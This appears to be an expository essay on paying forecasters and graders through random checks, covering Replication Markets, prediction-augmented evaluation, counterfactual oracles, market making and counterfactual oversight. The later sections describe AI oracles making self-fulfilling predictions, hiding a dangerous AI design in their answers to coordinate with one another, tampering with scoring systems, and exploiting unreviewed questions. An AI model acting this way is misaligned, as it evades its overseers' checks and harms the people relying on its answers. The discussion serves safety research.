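The final trader has seen everyone's reports and so should know more than any earlier trader. But an earlier trader might exaggerate to influence the final forecast. Hiding his report from the final trader would prevent this but give him a reason to move it towards what an uninformed person would guess. Srinivasan and colleagues instead rely on the traders who arrive in between. If enough of them bring independent information, one exaggerated report will have little effect on the final forecast. The last few traders receive a flat fee because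 too few reports follow theirs. If the market has a 2% chance of closing after each report and the last ten traders receive the fee, a new trader has an 82% chance of being paid by score.

Honest reporting is then an equilibrium under strong assumptions. Traders must be rational and indifferent to risk, start from the same beliefs about how everyone's information relates to the answer, and know all this about one another. Their pieces of information must also be independent given the true answer. If they have all read the same mistaken article, the final trader may be no better informed than the first.

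Srinivasan and colleagues say that traders earn nothing in uninformative equilibria, since they make money only by improving on the previous forecast. This removes the usual reward for agreeing without information, but traders could still collude secretly. If a group moves a market from 50% to 90% and the market closes there, the first member earns about 0.37 and can share it with the others. Honest traders who arrive later may correct the forecast only slowly, because they will treat the group's reports as evidence. Occasional expert review with scaled payoffs would expose the group to a loss, but the organiser would again need a trusted reviewer.

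### When graders know what will be checked

Random checks keep graders honest only if the graders can't tell which items staff will check. Suppose a student in the essay example has 100 essays to grade and learns which 25 staff will check. The student will grade those 25 carefully, because that earns 8.5 per essay, compared with 7 for writing "good" without reading the essay. The student can then write "good" on the other 75 without reading them, which saves three-quarters of the effort and doesn't reduce the reward for checked grades. Staff will find that 90% of the checked grades are correct, although only 75% of all the grades are. If the student knew that staff would check just one particular essay, only about 70% of all the grades would be correct.

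Scaling the reward doesn't help if a student knows which essays will be checked, because the student still has no reason to work on the others. A perfect record on the checked essays doesn't show that a student was honest, since one who had seen the list would produce the same record. Some peer-prediction rules are also vulnerable to a leaked list. Zarkoob and colleagues explain that two of the stronger designs assume a student follows the same strategy on every essay, and a student who has the list has a reason to treat checked and unchecked essays differently.

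Students may guess which essays staff will check, even if staff choose the sample after students submit their grades. For example, staff may tend to pick the longest essays. Calibration essays, whose correct grades are already known, are a particular risk because staff must choose them before grading begins. Mechanical TA 2 can mix them with ordinary submissions so that students don't know which they are grading. That protection would fail if the calibration essays came from an earlier year and former students had passed them on.

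Staff can look for a leak by comparing grades on checked and unchecked essays. In the example, the student would call about 66% of the checked essays "good" and 100% of the unchecked ones. This comparison requires no extra reviews, but a student could defeat it by writing "bad" on about a third of the unchecked essays at random. Reviewing a second, secret draw from the unchecked essays is more reliable. If staff reviewed 20 essays from each group, they would expect about 18 correct grades among those on the leaked list and at most about 14 among the rest.

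Supervised students in Mechanical TA 2 know without a leak that their reviews will be checked, because the system tells them which group they are in and a TA grades everything they review. Their good work shows that they can grade well, but not that they will keep grading well when checks become rare. Staff can learn whether they will only by checking them at random after they become independent.

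## Research claims of which only some are checked

Testing a published research finding costs far more than grading an essay, because someone usually has to replicate the study, which means repeating it with new participants. A replication normally counts as a success if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Gordon (2021) notes in *Estimating credibility of science claims* that large replication projects in the social and behavioural sciences have confirmed only about half of the published findings they tested. A cheap way to predict which findings will replicate would therefore be valuable.

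In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a programme called SCORE to look for one. According to the Center for Open Science, which coordinated the replications, the programme evaluated 3,900 claims with 865 collaborators and reported its main results in 2026. One of the forecasting teams, Replication Markets, ran bets on 3,000 of the claims under the gambled-asset rule. It expected other researchers to try to replicate only about 100 of them.

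### Bets on 3,000 findings

Gordon, a member of the team, describes the rules in his thesis. Each monthly round covered about 300 claims, with a week of surveys followed by two weeks of trading. Participants received 300 points per round, plus a bonus of up to 30% for regular participation, and lost any points they hadn't invested by the close of trading. A "yes" share paid one point if researchers tested the claim and it replicated, and a "no" share paid one point if they tested it and it didn't. Neither share paid anything if nobody tested the claim.

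The team converted the points into money only at the end of the project. It set aside $900 for each tested claim, or about $9,000 per round, and planned to divide each round's pool in proportion to the points participants earned.

These rules contain no explicit multiplier, but the $900 has the same effect as one. If researchers had tested all 300 claims in a round, a budget of $9,000 would have paid only $30 per claim. Testing one claim in 30 allowed the team to pay 30 times as much for each tested claim. In April 2020, the team expected about 125 tests instead of 100, apparently over the whole project, and reduced the amount to $750 for the sixth round, so the planned total hardly changed. Participants bet with free points, so nobody needed collateral or risked a large loss.

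The first round opened in September 2019, and forecasters received their prizes more than two years later. *Forecasting Newsletter* (2021) reports that the market paid out $142,000 for 121 settled questions. Twelve of these were about overall replication rates, and 30 came from an extra round on COVID-19 research. The remaining 79 covered 2.6% of the original 3,000 claims.

The number of people who took part is less clear. *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019) expected 500 forecasters, and Gordon's statistical tests imply that he analysed answers from 226 people in the opening survey. A few traders were much more active than the rest. The newsletter's author, who didn't remember participating much, won $809, and the most successful trader made about $10,000 and won six of the ten market rounds.

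That trader skimmed 2,578 papers for about two and a half minutes each. He began with a simple statistical model but later found it more profitable to predict how prices would move. This strategy is attractive when claims are rarely settled, because someone who buys a share at 50% and sells it at 60% gains points immediately and can invest them elsewhere, even if nobody ever tests the claim.

### Paying forecasters without waiting for the results

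About a third of the prize money went to the surveys. The team was able to pay it after each round because it used surrogate scoring, a method that Yang Liu and Yiling Chen proposed in 2018. Surrogate scoring compares a forecast with a reference answer built from people's forecasts, then corrects for the errors in that reference.

Suppose the reference answer is wrong 20% of the time, whether or not the finding would replicate. Let z be the reference answer, with 1 for "replicates" and 0 for "doesn't", and let S(r, z) be the quadratic score that a forecast r would earn if z were the truth. The surrogate score is

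[0.8 × S(r, z) − 0.2 × S(r, 1 − z)]/0.6.

A forecast of 70% should earn 0.91 if the finding replicates and 0.51 if it doesn't. Its surrogate score is about 1.04 when the reference answer is "replicates" and 0.38 when it is "doesn't replicate". If the finding would replicate, the forecaster gets 1.04 with 80% probability and 0.38 with 20% probability, which averages 0.91. If it wouldn't, the probabilities are reversed and the average is 0.51. The forecaster can therefore expect the same score as if someone had tested the claim.

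Dividing by 0.6, like dividing by the review probability, enlarges the payoffs to restore an incentive that would otherwise be weaker, in this case because of errors in the reference. It also increases the variance. If the reference were wrong 45% of the time, the divisor would be 0.1.

The calculation requires correct error rates and a reference whose errors are unrelated to the forecaster's. Replication Markets drew each reference answer at random, with a probability equal to the average survey forecast, and an algorithm estimated the error rates from the survey answers. If most participants wrongly trusted findings that sounded plausible, the reference answers would contain the same mistake and the scores would reward it. Peer graders who all judge essays by length create the same problem.

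The team also awarded the prizes by contest. It divided the claims into batches of ten, and the four participants with the best average scores on each batch won $80, $40, $20 and $20. As in the Deep Funding contests, participants who want to finish near the top may gain by exaggerating their forecasts. The team based these prizes on a version of the score that rewards ranking replicable findings above the others, so a participant could win with probabilities that were consistently too high or too low.

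Gordon planned to check whether the people with the best surrogate scores were also best at predicting the replications, but the pandemic delayed the replications, and he finished the thesis without their results.

### Which findings did researchers test?

*You are invited to join Replication Markets* told participants that an independent team would choose about 200 claims at random for testing, and that the forecasting team would not know which ones. *Replication Markets* (2020) also describes a decision market in which the forecasts would help direct the replications, but under Gordon's rules the claims are simply drawn at random.

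Feasibility must have influenced which tests researchers completed. In the first five rounds, a share could pay out only if researchers collected new data. From the sixth round, the team also accepted tests on an existing dataset similar to the original one, but only some claims have such a dataset. Pandemic restrictions then delayed new experiments. So the list of completed tests probably wasn't random, even if the first list of claims was.

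The organisers had considered that traders might anticipate this. In the first five rounds, the survey asked whether each claim was more or less likely than average to be chosen for replication. If everyone had believed the draw was uniform, they would have rated every claim's chance as average.

An uneven chance of testing affects where people spend their points. It doesn't by itself push a claim's price in the wrong direction, because "yes" and "no" shares both become worthless if the claim isn't tested. Suppose two claims both trade at 50%, and a trader thinks the first has a 70% chance of replicating and the second 80%. If both are equally likely to be tested, she should buy "yes" shares in the second. But if the first has a 5% chance of being tested and the second only 1%, a point spent on the first returns 0.07 points on average, and a point spent on the second returns 0.016. She should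 then buy the first, even though she thinks the second price is further off.

Points were scarce. Under the pricing formula that Gordon gives, moving a claim from 50% to 80% took about 132 points, so a participant with 300 points could do this for two of the month's 300 claims.

Some findings, such as those from a study of how people behaved during one particular election, may have no chance of being tested. No multiplier can give traders a reason to be accurate about these findings, just as none can in a decision market for actions that are never taken. Surrogate scoring can, at least in theory, because it doesn't need a test.

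Choosing claims by how easy they are to test also makes the market's accuracy harder to estimate. Suppose traders could tell that 500 of the 3,000 claims were easy to test and concentrated on them, so that the market was right about 80% of those claims and 60% of the others. If researchers tested only the easy claims, the market would appear to be 80% accurate, but its accuracy over all 3,000 would be about 63%. Inverse-probability weighting could correct this only if the organisers knew every claim's chance of being tested and none of those chances was zero.

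Gordon planned two analyses of whether participants anticipated which claims would be tested. One would have compared survey answers about selection with the claims that researchers tested. The team removed that survey question in February 2020, after deciding that participants hardly distinguished between the types of test, and dropped the analyses that depended on it. The other would compare the number of shares that traders held in tested and untested claims, but it had to wait for the replications.

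Even that comparison can't separate the effect of a higher chance of payment from other reasons to trade, since claims that are easy to test may also be easier to understand. The extra COVID-19 round can't isolate that effect either. Its participants expected researchers to test 20% to 50% of 100 claims, a far higher rate than in the main rounds, but the subject, the length of trading and the number of points also differed. A better experiment would randomly assign similar claims different chances of being tested and tell traders those chances.

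### Accuracy on 37 replications

SCORE's researchers eventually attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, according to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* measures the accuracy of the human forecasters against only 37 replications, each large enough to have a good chance of detecting a real effect.

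Replication Markets predicted 27 of the 37 outcomes correctly (73%). A second team, repliCATS, used structured group discussions instead of a market and got 25 right (68%). For both teams, the probability that a finding that replicated had received a higher forecast than one that didn't was 0.76, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

These are median results. The range for Replication Markets is 68% to 76%, or 25 to 28 correct predictions. The small number of replications creates much more uncertainty. If the 37 claims had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the market's accuracy would run from about 57% to 85%. The two-claim difference between the teams is therefore no evidence that betting works better than discussion.

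The result is similar to that of earlier markets, in which researchers later tested nearly every claim. Twardy (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, reported that those markets were right about 73% of 103 replications. The comparison can't rule out that rare testing made the markets less accurate, because the claims and prizes were also different, and with 37 replications a fall of ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

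Some of the accuracy may also have come from the starting prices. The team set these at 80%, 40% or 30% according to the strength of the original statistical evidence, which earlier projects had shown to be a useful predictor. The prices would have contained that information even if nobody had traded. Gordon's plan includes comparing the starting and final prices, which would show how much the traders added.

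Twardy, who led Replication Markets, thought that 80% to 90% accuracy should be possible. One reason he gave was that forecasters in the earlier markets had taken part only once and received no feedback. SCORE's traders took part in up to ten rounds, but they too traded without learning which of their earlier forecasts were right. Surrogate scores gave them feedback only on how their answers compared with other people's.

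### Gooen's prediction-augmented evaluation

Unlike replications, which produce a statistical result, many expensive reviews end in somebody's judgment. In 2018 Ozzie Gooen, a researcher who builds forecasting software, proposed extending such judgments to more cases through a method he called prediction-augmented evaluation.

In his example, Samantha rates research papers so carefully that many people trust her, but she can't read every paper. Other people spend a month predicting how she would rate each of 100 papers, and she then rates ten chosen at random. If she would normally spend 4 hours on each paper, she can spend 40 on each of the ten in the same total time. After a few rounds, outsiders can see how accurate the predictors are and use their forecasts for the papers Samantha never reads.

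Gooen called this benefit "scaling". He also expected a smaller benefit, "amplification", if the predictors' research helped Samantha reach better verdicts, though he warned that their arguments might bias her. He considered letting her pick the most questionable forecasts instead of drawing papers at random, but noted that predictors might then work only on the papers they expected her to pick.

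He did not settle on a payment scheme. He thought a conventional prediction market would take too much work for thousands of small questions, and suggested paying people according to the accuracy and number of their predictions. When a reader asked about incentives, he replied that experiments were the best way to make progress.

### Predicting a researcher's conclusions

Jacob Lagerros, Gooen and colleagues tried the idea in 2019. Their evaluator was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a freelance researcher known for checking claims in non-fiction books. She chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that Britain's legal climate before the Industrial Revolution was more favourable to industry than continental Europe's. She spent three minutes on an initial estimate for each claim and rated its importance.

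Nineteen forecasters, recruited mostly through a mailing list, then predicted how accurate Van Nostrand would judge each claim to be after about 45 minutes of research. They gave each prediction as a probability distribution over a scale from 0% to 100%. She then had six hours to research eight of the ten claims, drawn at random.

The forecasters didn't know which claims she would evaluate. They received a base payment plus an amount that depended on how far they outperformed the group's combined forecast, with more weight on important claims. The organisers did not scale the payments, though at a review probability of 80% the multiplier would have been only 1.25. They noted that if they added claims without adding evaluations, they would have to raise the rewards in proportion.

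After seeing the results, the organisers decided that their scoring had been too harsh and doubled the payments. The increase can't have affected the forecasters' effort unless they expected it. One of the organisers later guessed that people had spent time roughly in proportion to what they could earn. That is plausible, but nobody tested it by varying the chance of evaluation.

### What the forecasts were worth

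The group's average forecast did well, scoring about −0.5 on the organisers' logarithmic scale, where zero is perfect. That is roughly the score for giving 70% to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about −4, roughly the score for giving 5% to an event that happens. A second group, recruited through an online platform for paid tasks, did about as badly.

The two groups' results don't show that the first group was more skilled. The organisers added the second group after the main experiment. Its members put in less effort, didn't know that Van Nostrand would be the judge, and earned about $15 an hour, with a $35 bonus for the best three.

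Counting the value of everyone's time except their own, the organisers estimated that a combined forecast from the 19 people cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. But most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim. If all the forecasters cost about the same, two of them would have cost about 13% as much as Van Nostrand.

The next experiment will probably do less well than that figure suggests. The organisers pointed out that the first person to predict was often one of the best, and that later forecasters could see the earlier predictions and may have stayed close to them. They also suspected that most of the gain came from expressing more uncertainty than Van Nostrand had. If so, she might have achieved much of it herself by being less confident in her initial estimates.

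Their other main concern was that the forecasters could influence the verdict. Before she reached her conclusions, Van Nostrand read the sources and evidence the forecasters had collected. The organisers removed the forecasters' probabilities and general opinions from this material, and when she later saw the full predictions, she changed none of her verdicts. But a forecaster who supplied evidence for only one side could still have made his own prediction come true. Larger rewards for the few evaluated claims would give him more reason to supply one-sided evidence.

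Van Nostrand's conclusions barely changed when she spent three more hours on each of two claims and reread her notes on the others a week later. This shows that the forecasters were predicting stable verdicts, but those verdicts could still be wrong about history.

The experiment shows that a small group can predict one careful researcher's judgments on ten claims from one book when she will probably check each claim. The organisers described it as exploratory rather than rigorous. They doubted that the most important questions would be the easiest to hand over to forecasters, and they found it took a lot of work to write good questions. Since Van Nostrand evaluated eight of the ten claims, they couldn't learn whether forecasters would still do the research if she evaluated only one in a hundred.

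### Automated forecasters

Software could ease the problem of motivation, because a program that can assess one claim can assess thousands more with little extra effort. Its developers would then care less about the chance that researchers will test any particular claim than about the total number of tests. But SCORE's first attempts were disappointing. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the systems, which included a market among artificial traders, matched human opinion modestly well but couldn't distinguish replicable claims from the others.

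In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a public competition for automated forecasts. Each team received the results of past replications as training data and then predicted new ones. According to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, no model in the first round did better than giving every claim a 50% chance, but nearly all did in the second. The typical model's probability of ranking a replicable finding above one that failed rose from 0.53 to 0.66. SCORE's human forecasters reached 0.76, though on different claims.

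The third round was less encouraging. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that eight of 15 teams beat the 50% benchmark. This count uses each team's best model, which favors teams that entered several, because one of their models may have done well by luck.

The third round covered 46 claims from research on health behaviour, and researchers had completed replications of 41 (89%). The competition measured how well the programs could predict, but with so many claims tested, it wasn't a trial of rare review. It also didn't show how developers would behave if, like the traders in Replication Markets, they had to wait years for a few results.

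## AI oracles paid only when their answer is checked

The forecasts in Replication Markets were unlikely to affect whether a finding replicated, but other forecasts can change the events they describe. If a trusted AI system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money, which may cause the bank to fail. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, has an incentive to make such self-fulfilling predictions if it is rewarded for accuracy.

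Stuart Armstrong's remedy is to reward the oracle only for answers that nobody reads. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call this design a counterfactual oracle. They make the worst-case assumptions that the system is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it from their control, after which it could collect the maximum reward.

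### Removing the reward for self-fulfilling predictions

The oracle first gives its answer, and a random draw then decides what happens to it. With a small probability p there is an "erasure": nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. Otherwise the oracle receives zero and is switched off, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

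R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome, o is the answer and S is a proper scoring rule.

Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing a forecast of 30% doesn't change this, but publishing 90% starts a run that raises the chance to 90%. The table uses the quadratic score and an erasure probability of 1%.

| Forecast | Expected score if people read it first | Expected score in an erasure | Average reward for the counterfactual oracle |
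|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.0079 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.0043 |

An oracle scored on published forecasts does better by announcing 90%, because the announcement causes a run that makes the bank's failure nearly certain, and so easier to predict. When the forecast is erased, there is no announcement to cause a run, so 30% is the best answer. In the other 99% of cases, a forecast of 90% would still ruin the bank, but the oracle would earn nothing from it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same argument with a diagram in which events after publication no longer affect the reward.

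The oracle's best answer is therefore what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer. Such predictions are useful as warnings because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes, people who ask about future risks want predictions they can then prevent from coming true.

This method works less well for questions where reading the prediction changes the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company earned 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would otherwise earn 6 earned 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6, while a prediction of 10.5 would have been exactly right. The network learned to predict what each company would earn if nobody read the prediction, so its error fell to zero when predictions were erased but not when they were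 read.

### A different purpose from saving review costs

The organiser scores only a few forecasts because an answer can be scored safely only if nobody has read it. Scoring itself is easy, since everyone can see whether a bank has failed. Raising p, the chance that an answer is scored, therefore leaves users with fewer answers instead of taking more of reviewers' time. At 10%, users lose one answer in ten.

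Armstrong and O'Rourke use no multiplier, and adding one wouldn't change the oracle's best answer when the erasure probability is fixed. A multiplier could help if the oracle stood to gain a small reward from published answers. But it wouldn't help against an oracle that could seize its own reward channel, because that oracle could also give itself the larger amount.

The two purposes overlap when outcomes are expensive to judge. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody must test it after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, must choose from a short list of safe answers. The LessWrong user sandfort suggested a counterfactual version in a contest entry on uses for oracles. After an erasure, the organiser would evaluate an answer drawn at random from the list, and the oracle's reward would depend on whether it had chosen that answer.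 One advantage sandfort listed was that the organiser would almost never have to evaluate anything.

### Slow learning and unusual hidden cases

The oracle learns slowly because only erasures provide feedback. At p = 1%, it needs a million questions to get 10,000 scored answers, and some outcomes aren't known for months. Multiplying the rewards would give each scored answer more weight but wouldn't increase the number of scored answers. An organiser could instead start with past events, which the oracle can't have influenced, and use a high p while its answers are still too poor to be useful.

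*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle that plans its answers in an imagined world where erasures occur. No real answer is erased, so users receive every one. The answers depend on how well the oracle's model describes a world in which nobody reads them.

An advantage of real erasures is that an oracle that behaves well on the scored questions should also behave well on the rest. Dai (2019) explains why in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* by quoting Christiano. The draw comes after the answer and the oracle can't predict it, so the erased questions can't differ noticeably from the others. If the world changes, continued erasures let the oracle adjust, although Dai warns that it may perform very badly in the meantime.

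Erasing an answer can still change what happens after the draw. If customers panicked whenever the usual bank forecast failed to appear, the oracle would learn to predict the effects of that panic. Users might also respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

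The researcher Alex Turner objected that the scoring system is a physical machine, which a sufficiently capable oracle might tamper with. Dai first replied that a simple program comparing a stored answer with an independent record would be much harder to manipulate than a human judge. He later accepted part of the objection. Training can't distinguish an oracle that only predicts the record from one that would alter it given the chance, as long as neither has had that chance.

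### Coordination through answers that people read

Self-fulfilling predictions can return when there are several oracles, even if each is scored only on erased answers. A reader of Dai's post pointed out that if different groups use separate random draws, each oracle will learn from a world that the others' published answers have influenced.

Suppose two groups run identical oracles for the fictional companies, each with a 1% chance of erasure, and either oracle's published prediction affects profits as before. When the first oracle's answer is erased, the second's is still public 99% of the time. Each oracle therefore learns to predict profits that the other's prediction has raised. For the company that would earn 6, both predictions settle at about 10.4, close to the 10.5 of a fully self-fulfilling prediction. If a single draw erased both answers together, both oracles would predict 6.

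Armstrong himself described a deliberate version in *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*. Two oracles could each hide, in the last digits of an answer, the design of a dangerous AI that would give the other oracle the maximum reward. If one answer were erased, people would probably still read the other and might build the AI. Neither oracle gains directly from its own message, so each has a reason to send one only if it expects the other to reason the same way. This kind of cooperation without communication is called acausal trade.

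One reader described how oracles that consider only the direct effects of their own answers could still fail, even without bargaining. One oracle predicts share prices, another predicts crop yields, and both sets of numbers encode the same harmful AI. Once somebody builds the AI from either set, it manipulates shares and crops until both predictions come true. Each prediction would then have been correct even if the oracle that made it had given no answer. The reader suggested that each oracle should instead imagine a world in which every similar program also gives no answer, but conceded that it may be hard to define which programs count as similar.

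A shared draw would help only with oracles that take part in it. Another reader noted that even a single oracle might attempt the trade if it wasn't sure it was the only one. Armstrong thought that whether oracles would cooperate like this would depend on their incentives, the security around them and how they make decisions.

An oracle that answers many questions can also coordinate with itself. Suppose it predicts every day whether a bank will survive, and tries to maximize its total reward. If it predicts failure on Monday and that prediction is published, it gets no reward for it. But the published prediction makes the bank's failure nearly certain, so Tuesday's question is easier, and Tuesday's answer might be erased and scored. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the oracle to maximize only its current reward.

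In the discussion below Dai's post, Christiano said that most training algorithms in use roughly optimized each episode separately. Another researcher, Evan Hubinger, replied to Dai that training might still produce a system whose goals extend to later episodes, perhaps because such systems are simpler or easier for training to find.

### Hubinger's market in arguments

Many questions have no outcome that an automatic system could record. In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger (2020) proposed settling such questions by what a human would believe after hearing the relevant arguments, much like Christiano's earlier wagers. One model, here called the predictor, forecasts the human's final belief. A second model, the adversary, earns a reward for an argument that moves the forecast as far as possible. The two take turns until the forecast stops changing. The human then reads all the arguments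 and states a final belief, which determines the predictor's score.

For example, a doctor might judge whether a drug is safe for people with kidney disease. After two rounds, the doctor reads both arguments and gives a probability of 25%.

| Stage | Adversary's argument | Predictor's forecast | Adversary's reward | Predictor's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 60% | n/a | 0.12 |
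| Round 1 | A large trial found no kidney damage | 85% | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Round 2 | The trial excluded people with kidney disease | 30% | 0.55 | 0.003 |

The predictor did badly in round 1 because it did not anticipate the reply. With enough training, it should forecast about 25% from the start, and neither argument would change that forecast. Hubinger would then discard the adversary and use the predictor alone.

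Hubinger compares the predictor to a market maker and the adversary to a trader who can influence the event being traded. The trader profits by moving the event's probability away from the market price, so a stable price suggests that no further manipulation would change the probability much. In his scheme, the manipulations are arguments and the event is the human's conclusion.

The adversary must optimize only for its reward in the current round. In the example, it earns 0.80 over two rounds by misleading the predictor and then correcting it, but it would have earned only 0.30 by presenting both facts at once. Hubinger would use other tools to check that neither model plans ahead.

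The predictor can also make self-fulfilling forecasts. If the doctor sees and trusts a forecast of 85%, she may adopt it. Hubinger notes that the predictor therefore needs to behave like a counterfactual oracle.

### Asking the human about only some questions

In Hubinger's scheme, the human settles every training question. No published version seems to add random review and scaled rewards, but the likely effects can be inferred from the rules. If the doctor judged 100 of 1,000 questions, chosen at random after the arguments ended, multiplying the predictor's penalties by ten on those questions would keep the average penalty the same. The adversary's reward needs no multiplier, because it depends only on how far the forecast moves and can be given on every question.

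The doctor would save 90% of her time, but the predictor would receive a tenth as many corrections, and the adversary could keep earning rewards for arguments that sway the predictor but wouldn't convince the doctor. The draw would also have to stay secret, because a predictor that knew a question wouldn't be reviewed could swing between 0% and 100% without penalty, giving the adversary the maximum reward each round. This is a particular concern if the predictor and the adversary are copies of one model.

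### Would the forecast settle on the truth?

Readers of Hubinger's post doubted that the training would reach the right answer. One described a human who must count the heads among a very large number of coins but can look at only one coin at a time. She counts each unseen coin as half a head, so every coin the adversary reveals changes her estimate by half a head. An adversary that reveals random coins one by one keeps earning rewards, while one that lets the predictor learn the true total earns nothing. Hubinger replied that the adversary must be short-sighted, in the sense that it doesn't consider how its behaviour affects the predictor's training. The reader answered that he expected this part of the training to fail.

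The same reader argued that market making needs longer arguments than AI debate, in which two models argue before a human judge. If the judge can add only two numbers at a time, debaters can settle the sum of 1,024 numbers in about ten steps by repeatedly narrowing the dispute to half of the remaining list. In market making, the judge can't trust a claim about half the list, so she needs roughly a thousand steps.

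Hubinger answered that the judge could consult the predictor about each half of the list. By induction, a predictor that is right about short lists will then be right about longer ones. The reader objected that outside arithmetic, it's often unclear which questions are simpler, and two wrong answers could support each other.

Some beliefs may also take too long to settle. Another reader imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea, a question people still haven't resolved. A third suggested that the first argument might persuade the human to stop reading, which would leave the forecast stable but wrong. Hubinger accepted that some false arguments might remain more convincing than any true one, even after the human had heard every reply.

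In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) extend the method beyond yes-or-no forecasts. Copies of a model add information in turn, and each earns a reward for how much its contribution improved the human's decision, as judged at the end with all the information available. The number of contributors must be open-ended, because a fixed group could collude to maximize their total reward. They prove that in equilibrium the first copy gives information that no later copy can profitably add to, and the rest stay silent.

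That information may not be the best available. In their counterexample, one fact correctly shows that the human should change her decision. A second fact, which costs little to provide, misleadingly refutes the first. A third would refute the second, but it costs 100 to provide and the better decision is worth only 1. The first copy therefore withholds the first fact. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call their mechanism imperfect and hope to find a limit on how much worse its results can be.

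### What researchers have tested

Cameron Holmes built a small working version for an AI safety course in 2024. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, he showed that freely available language models could play both roles, but he had not implemented the training step and said the project fell short of evaluating the proposal.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *From Competition to Coordination*, using the same model as predictor and adversary in each trial. The exchange ended after ten forecasts, or earlier if the last three were within 20 percentage points of one another. The researchers compared the accuracy of the first and final answers on questions about facts, common sense and ethics.

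The Qwen models' accuracy rose by an average of 6 to 10 points on each set of questions. The average gains for the GPT and Llama models were mostly between 1 and 3 points, but both families lost about a point on questions about justice. Two of the five GPT models became less accurate on four of the five sets. The final answers were up to 8 points more accurate than those from debate, although debate sometimes produced a larger improvement over its own starting accuracy.

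These gains might come partly from giving a model several attempts at a question. Gho and colleagues told the adversary to move the forecast but didn't train either model on the resulting rewards, and no human gave a final judgment. They also assumed that both models argued in good faith. Their experiment therefore didn't test Hubinger's incentives.

No published test of market making seems to have used both trained models and a human judge. The evidence for counterfactual oracles is also limited, because Armstrong and O'Rourke's network predicted invented profits under a fixed formula and could not deliberately manipulate its readers.

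## Training AI systems on a random sample of human reviews

A machine can record whether a bank has failed, but a person has to judge whether a summary is fair or a purchase is wise. An AI system may act thousands of times while a person considers one decision, so Christiano proposed training the system to predict the person's judgment and asking the person only occasionally. He called this counterfactual oversight.

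### Acting on a predicted judgment

Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a copy of one of Christiano's blog posts, describes the procedure. Whenever the system needs guidance, it predicts what a human overseer would say if asked, and acts on that prediction. The overseer also studies a random sample of the decisions, perhaps 0.001% of them, and gives a verdict on each, which helps the system make later predictions. At that rate, a system that makes 10 million decisions a year would need about 100 verdicts.

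The verdict can arrive long after the action, so the overseer can spend hours reviewing a choice that the system made in a second. The overseer can also object to things that nobody thought to write into a rule. For example, a program told to buy any asset likely to rise in price might buy one that the authorities have frozen.

Christiano gives two reasons to keep some real reviews. Overseers need practice, although one person could stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day from thousands of machines. The system also needs examples to learn from. A system that already understands people may need very few, since anyone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to dropping them.

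Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that training on a random sample of human reviews is close to ordinary machine learning, in which developers label examples, train a model on them and then deploy it. But here the examples are a random sample of the system's real decisions, drawn after it has made them, so the reviewed decisions can't differ noticeably from the others. The same is true of the erased answers of a counterfactual oracle. There is evidence that models may behave differently when they recognize a test, which is another reason to sample this way.

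The human verdicts only train a predictor, as in Christiano's virtual moderation of forums, so the scheme needs no payoff multiplier. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended $50,000 grant for a project on the idea.

### Help from copies of the model

An overseer's verdict is of little use if the question is too hard for them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a remedy called iterated amplification. Its example is a choice between two designs for a city's transport system. A person divides the question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost and which passengers it would serve badly. Copies of the current model answer these, and the person combines their answers.

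The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person can use the improved model to answer slightly harder questions. The method works only if a person with several copies of the model can do better than one copy alone.

People work through only a sample of the questions. One model learns to imitate how they divide questions and combine answers, then produces the examples used to train another model.

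Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial tasks. In one, each of 64 items points to another, and the model must find where a chain of up to 63 steps ends. It can divide a 32-step chain into two 16-step chains, then divide each of those again. The model learned the five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. The latter used tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide a question.

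However, a program rather than people supplied the demonstrations, and it always divided the questions correctly. The paper acknowledges that the experiment therefore doesn't show whether people can divide real problems usefully. A person who overlooked an important subquestion would teach the second model to overlook it too, and the mistake could then enter thousands of training examples.

### Learning a reward from human judgments

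A simpler method has become much more common. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots. People compared short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a model learned to predict which clip they would prefer. Its predictions served as the agent's reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

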